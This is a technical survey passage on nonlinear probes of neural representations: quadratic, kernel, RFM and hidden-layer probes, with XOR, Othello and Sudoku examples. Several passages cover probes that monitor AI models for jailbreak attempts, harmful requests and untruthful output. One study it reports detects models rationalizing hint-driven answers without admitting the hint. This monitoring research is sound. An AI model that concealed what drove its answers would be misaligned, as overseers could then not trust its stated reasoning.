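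Many large families pass too, including the family of all continuous functions, so the third step limits the family's size by requiring it to be a finite-dimensional *linear space*, meaning the set of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. Lee and Kondor prove that the only such families of continuous scores are the polynomials up to a fixed degree, apart from the family containing only the zero function.

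Sine and ReLU show why other functions are excluded. If a family contains sin(h₁), rescaling h₁ adds sin(2h₁), sin(3h₁) and so on, and no finite list generates them all. If it contains ReLU(h₁), shifting h₁ can move the kink to infinitely many places. But if it contains h₁², replacing h₁ with h₁ + h₂ adds only h₁h₂ and h₂², and replacing it with h₁ + 1 adds only the linear and constant terms. After that, no change of coordinates adds anything new.

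Almira and Hu's *Characterization of polynomials by their invariance properties* (2025) proves a related theorem and traces the idea to earlier work by Loewner and by Laird and McCann. Lee and Kondor's contribution is connecting the idea to the choice of a probe.

### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem rules out neural networks because it requires a linear space, and the sum of two networks with m hidden units may need 2m. A change of coordinates, by contrast, preserves the network's form. A single-hidden-layer probe computes w₂ᵀg(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Replacing h with Gh + t turns W₁ into W₁G and b₁ into W₁t + b₁, which gives another network of the same width.

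Like a network of fixed width, the low-rank quadratic family is not closed under addition. For example, the products ab and cd each have CP rank 1, but their sum has CP rank 2. The family therefore fails the conditions of Lee and Kondor's theorem, although they use it in most of their experiments.

Every low-rank quadratic probe belongs to the finite-dimensional space of all quadratics, while no finite-dimensional space contains every network of a given width. However, fixing the width also limits what a network can express. The theorem is a good reason to use all products instead of a hand-picked set, but a much weaker reason to prefer a low-rank quadratic probe to a small hidden layer.

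The symmetry is also exact only at the readout. For an affine change to a middle layer's vectors to leave the output intact, later layers would have to undo it, but they process those vectors with nonlinear operations. For example, stretching one coordinate changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so a step that rescales vectors to a fixed length no longer gives equivalent results. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers, which most of their Pythia experiments probe, may have other symmetries, or only approximate ones.

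Real models never have exactly equal outputs. Lee and Kondor show that if the average squared distance between two models' scores is ε², a linear map aligns their final vectors with an average squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's readout. Similar output probabilities do not guarantee such an alignment. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with nearly the same output distributions whose representations differ by a nonlinear transformation. The results are compatible because a large change in the score of a very unlikely token barely changes the probabilities.

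Linear maps between models transfer probes for some properties but not for others. Lee and Kondor trained linear probes at three quarters of the depth of Qwen-2.5-7B and moved them to Mistral-7B with a linear map fitted on unlabelled text. AUROC fell only from 0.975 to 0.972 for sentiment and from 0.976 to 0.926 for toxicity, but from 0.974 to 0.669 for attempts to bypass a model's safety training. On a network with random weights, the same three probes scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Because the probes were linear, the experiment doesn't test whether quadratic ones would transfer.

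Even when a change of coordinates leaves a probe family the same, it can change the trained probe, because penalties on large weights and the optimiser both depend on the coordinates. Lee and Kondor tested this on 29 directions from Pythia-70M. They changed the coordinates at random 20 times, retrained each probe every time, and measured how much its AUROC varied.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Standard deviation across coordinate systems |
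|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.969 | 0.0008 |
| CP rank 1 | 0.985 | 0.0011 |
| CP rank 2 | 0.986 | 0.0027 |
| Squares only, no cross products | 0.978 | 0.0030 |
| Full quadratic | 0.985 | 0.0040 |
| Neural network | 0.848 | 0.1883 |

This order doesn't match the theory. The full quadratic family is stable under a change of coordinates and the squares-only family is not, yet the squares-only family varied less. Networks of fixed width are also stable as a family, but they varied most. The measured differences must therefore come largely from training, and the network's low average suggests that its training sometimes failed altogether.

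### Targets of known degree

Lee and Kondor extended the XOR experiment to higher degrees by placing 2N points evenly around a circle and giving them alternating labels. The four-point case, N = 2, is XOR. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 scored about 0.50 and polynomials of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995 on held-out points.

The proof for XOR generalises. Any polynomial of degree below N has the same sum over the "yes" points as over the "no" points, so it can't be positive at every "yes" point and negative at every "no" point. This is the only constraint, and for N = 8 some polynomial of degree 7 labels 15 of the 16 points correctly. The trained probe is still at chance because, as with XOR, the logistic loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. A score of 0.50 therefore proves that no probe in the family is perfect, but the best one is much more accurate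 than that score suggests.

Not every product looks nonlinear. In another experiment, the target was the area xy of a rectangle whose sides vary evenly between 0 and 1, with both sides embedded in a 64-dimensional vector. A linear probe explained 85.3% of the variance. The reason is that

xy = ½x + ½y − ¼ + (x − ½)(y − ½)

and the last term accounts for only a seventh of the variance. For ±1 features with equal frequencies, the linear part disappears. How well a linear probe approximates a product therefore depends on the averages of the two features, and a high linear score doesn't rule out a target that is quadratic by definition.

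The full quadratic probe explained all of the variance in area, and the probe with one product term explained 98.4%. One term is enough for an exact solution, so the missing 1.6% is a failure of training. The full quadratic probe has a convex loss, so its training can't get stuck in a poor local solution as a low-rank probe's can. For classification, Lee and Kondor train the low-rank probe from 30 to 50 random starting points and keep the best result on validation data.

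They also gave two Pythia models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." Linear probes read each of the three truth values perfectly at every layer tested. Polynomials of the three probe scores needed degree 1 for "A and B", degree 2 for "A or B but not both" and degree 3 for three-way parity. On parity, degree 2 never exceeded an AUROC of 0.68. Lee and Kondor conclude that the required degree depends on the task, not the layer. However, the polynomials' only inputs were three perfect scores, so almost no other result was possible. The experiment would also not have detected a layer that already stored the answer to "A or B but not both" along a separate direction.

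### Subject–verb agreement from 60 scores

Subject-verb agreement is a more natural test because it depends on the product of two features, the grammatical number of each word. Lee and Kondor first trained 30 linear probes on single words for properties such as part of speech, number and tense. They applied these probes to a subject and a verb, joined the 60 scores into one vector, and trained further probes on it to predict whether the two words agree. A quadratic function of linear scores is also quadratic in the original activations, so these two-stage probes are still quadratic.

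The last two rows of the table show probes trained directly on the activations of the two words.

| Probe | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-410M, training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 60 scores | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.754 |
| Full quadratic, 60 scores | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| CP rank 1, 60 scores | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| Linear, activations | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 | – |
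| "Bilinear", activations | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 | – |

The linear probe scores above the 0.5 that the XOR example would suggest, probably because singular words are more common than plural ones. If two thirds of subjects and verbs were singular, four out of five agreeing pairs would be two singular words. Counting singular words would then give an AUROC of 0.8. The linear score of 0.755 is therefore not evidence that the model stores agreement along a direction.

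No direction could store agreement, because the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences and the model never processed them together. Lee and Kondor paired words this way so that the probe couldn't identify agreeing pairs from signs that both words came from the same text. The experiment shows that number can be read from Pythia's representation of each word and that a single multiplication is enough to compare the two, but it doesn't show how Pythia represents agreement. Huang and colleagues' probes for combinations of colour and shape are better evidence about a model, because their images contained the combinations.

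A harder version of the task reverses the label when the verb is in the past tense. The label is then the parity of three features, which no quadratic probe can compute exactly. The CP rank 1 probe still scored 0.803 on Pythia-410M, against 0.614 for the linear probe, so uneven frequencies must explain part of its score here too.

A quadratic probe can also beat a linear one on a target unlike XOR. Lee and Kondor probed for whether a word is both a singular noun and the subject of its clause. If the three features (singular, noun and subject) were perfect ±1 values, a linear probe could solve this by adding them and setting a high threshold. On Pythia-410M's actual scores, linear probes reached 0.973 and full quadratic probes 0.987, while degree 3 added almost nothing. Imperfect scores are enough to explain such a gain, because products can help combine noisy evidence.

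### Why the activations did worse than the scores

On agreement, the CP rank 1 probe beat the "bilinear" probe on activations by 20 to 24 points and the linear one by 22 to 32. Lee and Kondor conclude that combining the scores of simple probes works better than fitting interactions in the full hidden space. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because their "bilinear" probe multiplies only matching coordinates of the two words. This makes it a diagonal probe, without the cross terms it needs if the model stores number along different directions in subjects and verbs.

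The 60 scores also contain extra supervision, because the probes that produced them had already been trained on words labelled for number. In a related test on Pythia-410M, a fixed rule that thresholds the scores, with no training on agreement, had a balanced accuracy of 0.805, compared with 0.730 for the "bilinear" probe trained on the activations. Finding the two directions that encode number is therefore much of the task, whatever function then combines them. Training a CP rank 1 probe directly on the activations would show how much the function class adds, but Lee and Kondor do not report one.

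### When a quadratic probe fails for lack of data

Every CP rank 1 probe is also a full quadratic probe, so the full quadratic family contains a probe that scores 0.955 on agreement. Training on the full family found one that scores 0.872, and the function class cannot explain the shortfall.

The training scores suggest that the full quadratic probe overfits. It ranks its training pairs perfectly but scores 13 points lower on new ones. The linear probe does equally badly on training and test data, so more examples would not help it much. The quadratic probe had 1,830 features and 4,000 training pairs. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear classifier with p features can typically separate about 2p randomly labelled examples, which here means about 3,700. The quadratic probe was therefore close to being able to memorise any labels, so its perfect training score is almost no evidence about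 agreement.

The problem disappears with fewer inputs. In another of Lee and Kondor's experiments, probes predicted whether a model had wrongly answered a harmful request or wrongly refused a harmless one from just two inputs, a score for the request's risk and a score for refusal. The full quadratic probe reached an AUROC of 0.974 and the CP rank 1 probe 0.976, compared with 0.906 for a linear probe.

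Tuning may account for part of the gap on agreement. Lee and Kondor used the same penalty on large weights for all their logistic probes, including the full quadratic one, without adjusting it for the number of features. A stronger penalty might have reduced the overfitting. The CP rank 1 probe also had an advantage because it was the best of many runs on validation data.

On raw activations the shortage of data is far worse. By the same theorem, a full quadratic probe at d = 4,096 could memorise random labels for almost 17 million examples, so its failure on new data does not rule out a simple quadratic code in the representation. A low-rank probe is a better first test, and adding terms one at a time shows whether the target needs more of them. But it may fail because training stopped at a poor solution. Retraining from new starting points checks for this, and retraining with more examples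 shows whether data still limits the score.

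## Kernel probes on one representation

Quadratic probes assume that a property depends on products of coordinates. A kernel probe makes a looser assumption, that inputs with similar representations usually share a label. It stores its training vectors h₁, …, h_N and scores a new vector by its similarity to each of them:

s(h) = Σₙ αₙ k(h, hₙ) + b

Training sets the coefficients αₙ. In *kernel ridge regression*, a common choice, α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where y lists the labels, K holds the similarity between each pair of training examples, and λ is a penalty. The offset b is usually zero. Suppose two training examples, one positive (+1) and one negative (−1), are at distance 2. With an RBF kernel of bandwidth σ = 1, their similarity is 0.14, and with λ = 0 the coefficients are 1.16 and −1.16. A new vector between them, at distance 0.5 from the positive example and 1.5 from the negative one, has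 similarities of 0.88 and 0.32. Its score is 1.16 × (0.88 − 0.32), or about 0.65, so the probe labels it positive.

### Flexibility without a fixed parameter count

A kernel probe has about one coefficient per training example, whereas the number of parameters in a linear probe doesn't depend on the amount of data. A kernel probe also has to store the training examples, though a support vector machine sets some coefficients to zero and can discard the corresponding examples. Neither the number of coefficients nor the number of stored examples measures how flexible the probe is.

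A better measure is the *effective degrees of freedom*, the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over the eigenvalues μ of K. For linear regression without a penalty, this is normally the number of weights. With 1,000 examples, λ = 0.01 and a bandwidth so narrow that no two examples are similar, K is the identity matrix and the sum is 990. The probe can then fit almost any labels, but it learns nothing that helps it predict labels for new vectors. With a bandwidth so wide that every similarity is 1, K has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the sum is about 1, and the probe gives every input the same score. Raising λ to 1 reduces the sum for the narrow bandwidth from 990 to 500.

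When the bandwidth is wide but somewhat short of that extreme, an RBF probe is nearly linear. The kernel is then approximately 1 − ‖h − hₙ‖²/(2σ²). In a support vector machine with a constant term, the coefficients sum to zero, so the ‖h‖² terms cancel and leave a weighted sum of h's coordinates. If a tuned RBF probe only matches a linear one, the tuning may have selected a wide bandwidth.

*HIDE and Seek* (2025) shows how much bandwidth can matter for language models. It detects false statements with a kernel measure of statistical dependence between hidden states, not with a classifier. On Llama-3-8B, performance was stable at bandwidths of about 22 and above but worsened rapidly at about 2 and below.

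### Learning which directions matter

An ordinary RBF kernel weights every direction equally. Suppose the label depends on whether two ±1 features match, and the vector also has 98 irrelevant coordinates with variance 1. Changing one feature adds 4 to the squared distance between two examples, but the irrelevant coordinates add about 196, with a standard deviation of 28. Which vectors are close to each other therefore depends mostly on the irrelevant coordinates.

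*Recursive feature machines* (RFMs), which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn a better distance. They use the kernel

k(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))/L)

where L is the bandwidth and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts. M starts as the identity matrix, and training then repeats two steps:

1. Fit a kernel ridge regression f with the current M.
2. Compute the gradient of f at every training example, and replace M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ.

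The gradient is the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the new M stretches distances along directions that affect the score and shrinks the others. If the first fit learned the matching rule perfectly, f would be ab and its gradient would be (b, a, 0, …, 0). Averaging over the four combinations of a and b would give an M with a 1 on the diagonal for each of these two features and zeros elsewhere, so the next kernel would ignore the other coordinates. A real first fit is much noisier, which is why the steps repeat. For a linear target w·h, M is wwᵀ, which has rank 1, so the number of large eigenvalues of M indicates how many directions the fitted score uses.

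In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used RFMs to detect concepts in language models and to steer the models' output. They trained one RFM per layer and took the top eigenvectors of each M as concept directions. The detector projects the activations onto these directions, and a second model combines the projections from all layers. A later version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

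### How much comes from the kernel?

The table gives F1 scores on Llama-3.1-8B. Where two methods appear, the first finds the directions in each layer and the second combines the layers.

| Task | Best layer, linear | Best layer, RFM | Linear + linear | Linear + RFM | RFM + linear | RFM + RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucinated answers) | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
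| HaluEval, general | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.713 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| FAVA (hallucinated text) | 0.603 | 0.614 | 0.620 | 0.617 | 0.652 | 0.652 |
| HaluEval-Wild (six query types) | 0.651 | 0.674 | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.783 | 0.814 | 0.798 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.689 |
| ToxicChat (toxic prompts) | 0.648 | 0.566 | 0.687 | 0.729 | 0.645 | 0.722 |
| TruthGen (untruthful statements) | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.890 | 0.870 |
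| Average | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.754 | 0.746 |

Switching from linear regression to an RFM in the best layer raises the average by less than 0.004, while keeping linear regression but combining layers raises it by 0.020. Doing both, with a linear combiner, raises it by 0.024, so most of the average gain comes from combining layers. Results vary more on individual tasks. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, a single-layer RFM scored 0.850 on AgentHarm, compared with 0.669 for linear regression, but only 0.686 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.734.

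RFM + linear, the most successful combination on average, is a linear function of the activations. It takes one direction c from each layer and computes a weighted sum of the projections c·h, which a linear probe on all the layers together could also compute. The kernel helps find the directions but is not used in the final score. Even if the RFM had solved XOR, this detector could not, because M would then have two equally important directions, neither of which separates the classes alone. Its advantage over linear + linear therefore comes from a difference in training, as with the RBF structural probe. In the linear + RFM column, combining the linear scores nonlinearly gives no average improvement over combining them linearly.

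An RFM was part of the winning detector on every task, as Beaglehole and colleagues stress. Some of those wins could be luck, because four of the eight detectors they trained with linear regression, logistic regression or RFMs include an RFM. They also tuned RFMs more, trying 30 combinations of bandwidth and penalty for them and 11 penalties for linear regression, and mostly left logistic regression at its default settings. On HaluEval-Wild, with 50 test queries per split, the standard deviations are larger than most of the differences between detectors.

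In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested the kernel's own predictions on one layer at a time. They gave three language models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. The probe had to predict whether a model that chose the hinted option would have chosen it without the hint. In most combinations of model, dataset and hint, the RFM's AUROC on the last layer was at least as high as the linear probe's. The advantage was clearest before the model had written any reasoning. After the reasoning, the RFM did better on Qwen and Gemma, and the linear probe did better on Llama. This is better evidence for a nonlinear gain because combining layers cannot explain it, though the RFM was again tuned over more settings (18 against 5).

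In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) found the opposite on sentences about environmental, social and governance topics. Linear probes were more accurate than RFM directions in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 4.8 points on average when the RFM method used only its top direction. Using the top five directions often lowered accuracy further. However, the linear method learned how to weight the layers, whereas the RFM method took an unweighted average of cosine similarities over them. Averaging the similarities of the five directions also discards any nonlinear relation between them. Hazenoot and colleagues did not use the kernel predictor for scoring, so the result counts only against this way of using RFM directions.

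### Erasing a property for one kernel

A kernel probe can also fail because it uses the wrong kernel. In an extreme example, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022, *Kernelized Concept Erasure*) tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, which represent each word without context. Before the removal, every kernel classifier they tried, including a linear one, could tell male-associated from female-associated words with over 99% accuracy.

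Their method is a game in a kernel's feature space. A classifier tries to predict gender while an opponent looks for a direction whose removal makes the prediction as bad as possible. Because later models need ordinary vectors, a neural network then learns to change the original vectors in a way that reproduces the removal. Ravfogel and colleagues trained new classifiers on the changed vectors, with these accuracies:

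| Kernel used for removal | New classifier, same kernel and settings | New polynomial classifier, other settings | New RBF classifier, other settings | Single-hidden-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Polynomial | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| RBF | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Laplace | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Removal worked reasonably well against classifiers with the kernel it targeted, but whichever kernel it used, classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender, with a few exceptions. Even a polynomial classifier recovered gender almost perfectly when its settings differed from those used for removal. The exceptions were classifiers with a sigmoid kernel, which scored 0.49 whichever kernel removal used, and to a lesser degree those with a linear kernel (0.54 to 0.65) or an equal mixture of all the kernels (0.49 to 0.64).

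The failure of the RBF removal is surprising in theory. With enough examples, an RBF kernel of any fixed bandwidth can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region. If no RBF classifier could do better than guessing, however much data it had, no other classifier could either. But the experiment used a finite vocabulary, approximated the feature space with 1,024 dimensions and removed only one direction. The network that produced the changed vectors was also approximate, and may have made some of the original linear code nonlinear.

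One failed kernel probe is weak evidence that information is missing. On these vectors, a polynomial probe scored 0.98 with some settings and 0.59 with others, and the lower score alone would have suggested that little gender information remained. Ravfogel and colleagues had altered the vectors specifically to defeat the probe that scored 0.59, so such a large gap is less likely in ordinary representations. Even there, a negative result needs to be checked with several bandwidths and penalties, and preferably with another family of probe.

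### Gaussian process probes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that determines how similar a function's values are at two points. As a probe, it gives a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single score. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) appends a constant 1 to each activation vector and uses a cosine kernel, which measures the angle between two of the resulting vectors. The Gaussian process is then equivalent to a distribution over linear functions of the normalised vectors, so these probes are less flexible than ones with an RBF kernel. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, their AUROC was similar to that of ordinary linear probes.

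These probes add a distinction between two reasons for a probability near 0.5. The probe may have too few relevant examples, or many examples with mixed labels. Wang and colleagues tested this by randomly changing some positive labels to negative. The probe's probabilities followed the true proportion of positives more closely than those of an ensemble of 100 linear probes. It also recognised unfamiliar inputs about as well as the best alternative method, but this was an easy test because the unfamiliar images were random noise.

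This distinction depends on the function class. With many balanced XOR examples, a distribution over linear functions would concentrate near a probability of 0.5, so a label fully determined by the inputs would look inherently ambiguous. An RBF kernel could avoid this mistake, given enough data.

### What a successful kernel probe leaves open

When an RBF probe succeeds on new inputs, vectors that are close at the chosen bandwidth tend to share labels. The classes could lie on either side of a flat boundary, form the four clusters of XOR, or be arranged with one surrounding the other. The data could also contain hundreds of small clusters, one for each topic. The coefficients αₙ show which training examples matter, but not which of these arrangements the model uses.

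Comparing an RBF probe with a linear one reveals little about the form of any nonlinear structure. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) found that RBF probes on networks for particle-detector data gained little over linear probes for one nuclear reaction and more for another. It attributed the larger gain to class structure that no single linear boundary captures. Even if that is right, the structure could be as simple as a product of two features or much more complicated.

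Testing a polynomial kernel helps identify the source of an RBF kernel's gain over a linear one. *ProKeR* (2025) adapted models that handle images and text to new classification tasks, using 16 examples per class. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy was 72.34% with a linear kernel, 76.61% with a squared inner product and 76.75% with an RBF kernel, so products of two coordinates were enough for almost all of the gain. Some of the gain may still come from training, because a fourth kernel, ¾(1 − ‖x − y‖²), scored 74.43%. For vectors of length 1, this kernel equals 1.5x·y − 0.75, which is linear in each vector unless the method sets negative values to zero.

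Other nonlinear probes can score higher than an RBF probe, although *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) uses an RBF probe's score as an approximate ceiling. Its vectors have length 1, so its kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²), equals e⁻² exp(2x·y). Expanding exp(2x·y) gives powers of x·y with weights of 2, 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.27 for degrees 1 to 5. The kernel contains polynomials of every degree but gives less and less weight to those above degree 2, so an RBF probe may need far more data than a better-matched probe to learn a complicated rule.

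Two questions from the same benchmark may have similar activations because of their format, so a kernel probe could label one correctly by matching it to the other. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) addresses this by permuting labels between whole tasks instead of individual questions, then retraining the probe. With five tasks in each of two categories, there are 252 ways to assign the tasks to the categories. If the training and test questions come from the same tasks, a kernel probe that only recognises tasks should do about as well with the wrong assignments as with the right one.

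## Probes with a single hidden layer

A kernel probe compares each new vector with its stored training examples. A single-hidden-layer probe stores only weights. With m ReLU units and one output, its score is

s(h) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(uⱼ·h + cⱼ) + b

Training sets the input weights uⱼ, the constant cⱼ and the output weight vⱼ of each unit, as well as the overall constant b.

### A fold for each unit

Each unit divides the representation space along the flat surface uⱼ·h + cⱼ = 0. Its output is zero on one side and rises in proportion to the distance from the surface on the other. The total score is therefore linear except at these surfaces, where its slope changes. The boundary between two classes bends where it crosses one of them.

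Between folds, the probe is a linear probe whose weights are the sum of vⱼuⱼ over the active units. Crossing the fold of unit j adds vⱼuⱼ to that sum or removes it.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the largest number of regions that m folds can create in d dimensions as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(m, 0) to C(m, d). In a plane, two folds give up to 4 regions, three give 7 and twenty give 211. If d is at least m, the sum is 2ᵐ, so a probe of width 10 on BERT-base can apply up to 1,024 linear probes, one per region. As separate probes, these would need 787,456 parameters, but the hidden-layer probe has only 7,701 because it builds all of them from the same ten vectors. Its boundary can therefore bend less freely than the number of regions suggests.

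### XOR with two units

The earlier two-unit solution to the agreement version of XOR has u₁ = (1, 1), u₂ = (−1, −1), c₁ = c₂ = 0, v₁ = v₂ = 1 and b = −1.

| a | b | a = b? | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Together, the two units give the probe weights (1, 1) on one side of the line a + b = 0 and (−1, −1) on the other. A single unit can't solve the problem because its score only rises or only falls along u₁, which leaves one flat boundary. Adding a direct linear term to the probe makes one unit enough, since |a + b| = 2ReLU(a + b) − (a + b).

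With other weights, two units can multiply a graded feature by a binary one. Let t be +1 or −1, and let x be any number between −M and M. Then

|x + Mt| − M = xt

For M = 3, x = 0.4 and t = −1, the left side is 2.6 − 3 = −0.4. The feature t determines whether the output is x or −x.

### Squares instead of ReLUs

Replacing the ReLU with a square gives Σⱼ vⱼ(uⱼ·h + cⱼ)² + b. This is a quadratic probe with CP rank at most m, because each square is a linear score multiplied by itself. One squared unit solves XOR, since ½(a + b)² − 1 equals ab when both features are ±1.

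Width has a different effect with each function. With d + 1 squared units, the probe can already express every quadratic score, so further units add nothing and three-way parity remains out of reach. Three ReLU units can compute parity. If z = a + b + c, the score

ReLU(z + 3) − 2ReLU(z + 1) + 2ReLU(z − 1) − 1

equals abc for all eight combinations of signs. More ReLU units keep enlarging the function class, and a wide enough layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. "Single hidden layer" therefore covers everything from a probe that can do little more than reverse a linear score to one flexible enough to memorise word types, as Hewitt and Liang's default width of 1,000 did.

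### Black and white, or mine and yours?

The best-known use of a hidden-layer probe involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random games. The model never received a board position, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

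Li and colleagues then probed the model's vectors for whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes never reached 80% accuracy, while probes with one hidden layer reached 98.3%. They concluded that the representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

As the first Othello example showed, the solution was to label each disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. With these labels, linear probes on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). The table combines the accuracies from both papers, in percent. The last two columns are for a network with random weights.

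| After layer | Linear, colour | Hidden layer, colour | Linear, mine or yours | Random network: linear, colour | Random network: hidden layer, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 72.4 | 74.5 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 |

Nanda and colleagues list 90.9% under layer 0, but that is too high for the vectors that enter the model, which encode only the latest move. The figure must come from after the first layer, so the table shifts that column by one layer. Their own figures for the linear colour probe reach at most 75.0%, lower than those of Li and colleagues.

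Even a probe with 75% accuracy may recover almost no information about colour. On average over a game, about 47% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 73.5%. Recognising empty squares is easy because it only requires knowing which moves have been played, and a random network preserves much of that information.

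A disc's colour is the product of ownership and turn, and each player moves about half the time, so a linear probe fails on colour as it does on XOR. A probe with one hidden layer can recover colour if the model stores ownership and turn along separate directions. Let x be +1 for "my" disc, −1 for "your" disc and 0 for an empty square, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Two ReLU units can then compute |x + Mt| − M, which equals the colour xt for any constant M ≥ 1.

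In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an informal account of the discovery, Nanda tested this explanation's prediction that colour should be linear when t is fixed. Linear colour probes trained only on black's turns or only on white's were almost perfectly accurate, and their weight vectors were nearly exact opposites. Splitting the data by a suspected second factor is a useful check whenever a hidden-layer probe far outperforms a linear one. In this case, the clue to the second factor was a neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, but to the opposite colours on alternate moves.

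Nanda suspects that the original probe had learned this XOR, though he presents this as speculation. He says the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

### What the random network could not reveal

Li and colleagues also trained probes on a random network, to check whether the probe was computing the board state itself. After layer 7, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 20.5 points on the trained network but by only 2.5 on the random one. This is good evidence that the probe had not computed the board from the list of moves, which would have required tracking every flipped disc.

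The comparison with a random network could not rule out a smaller contribution from the probe. A random network has no accurate ownership feature for the probe to multiply by the turn, so that multiplication gains little. On the trained network, the same multiplication accounts for nearly the whole gap between the two colour probes. A quadratic probe with one product term for telling black from white would have been more informative than a wide hidden layer. If it had succeeded, the obvious next step would have been to identify the two factors.

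*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found an advantage for the relative labels in a separately trained Othello model, and linear probes worked even on a model with one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that the models learned very similar board features.

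Whether a representation is nonlinear therefore depends partly on the label the probe predicts. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. The neuron is linear in squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation, but nonlinear in distance.

The choice of "mine" and "yours" as labels is still not arbitrary, because their meaning does not depend on the probe. A label defined from just any direction in the representation would be linear by construction but would usually mean nothing. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the model's task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in those terms.

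### Digits, candidates and constraints in Sudoku

The choice of label also affected how well probes worked on a model that solves Sudoku, a puzzle on a 9 × 9 grid in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer model on step-by-step solutions, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then trained linear probes to predict three kinds of label from the vector that follows the puzzle's given digits.

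| Question | Number of probes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 0.8 |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 1.0 |
| Does this row, column or box contain this digit? | 243 | 1.0 |

The first score is ordinary accuracy. The other two are stricter because they require every yes-or-no answer in a group to be right.

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model organises the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes, not by cells. But the second kind of probe also concerns single cells, so the important change is that it predicts what the rules still allow in a cell instead of what the cell contains.

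A digit can go in an empty cell only if the cell's row, column and box all lack it. Let r, c and q be 1 if the row, column and box contain the digit, and 0 otherwise. The score ½ − r − c − q is positive only when all three are 0, so a linear probe can combine the three features. If the features have perpendicular directions of equal length, the weight vectors for two cells should have a cosine of 1/3 if the cells share one of the three, and 2/3 if they share two. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that share none. This agreement is strong evidence that the candidate probes combine the row, column and box features in this way.

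However, a probe on the 243 row, column and box features cannot always determine a cell's contents, no matter how many hidden units it has. Suppose row 1 has a 3 in column 1 and a 7 in column 4, and row 2 has a 7 in column 1 and a 3 in column 4. Swapping the 3s and 7s in these four cells leaves the same digits in every row, column and box, so the two grids have identical features.

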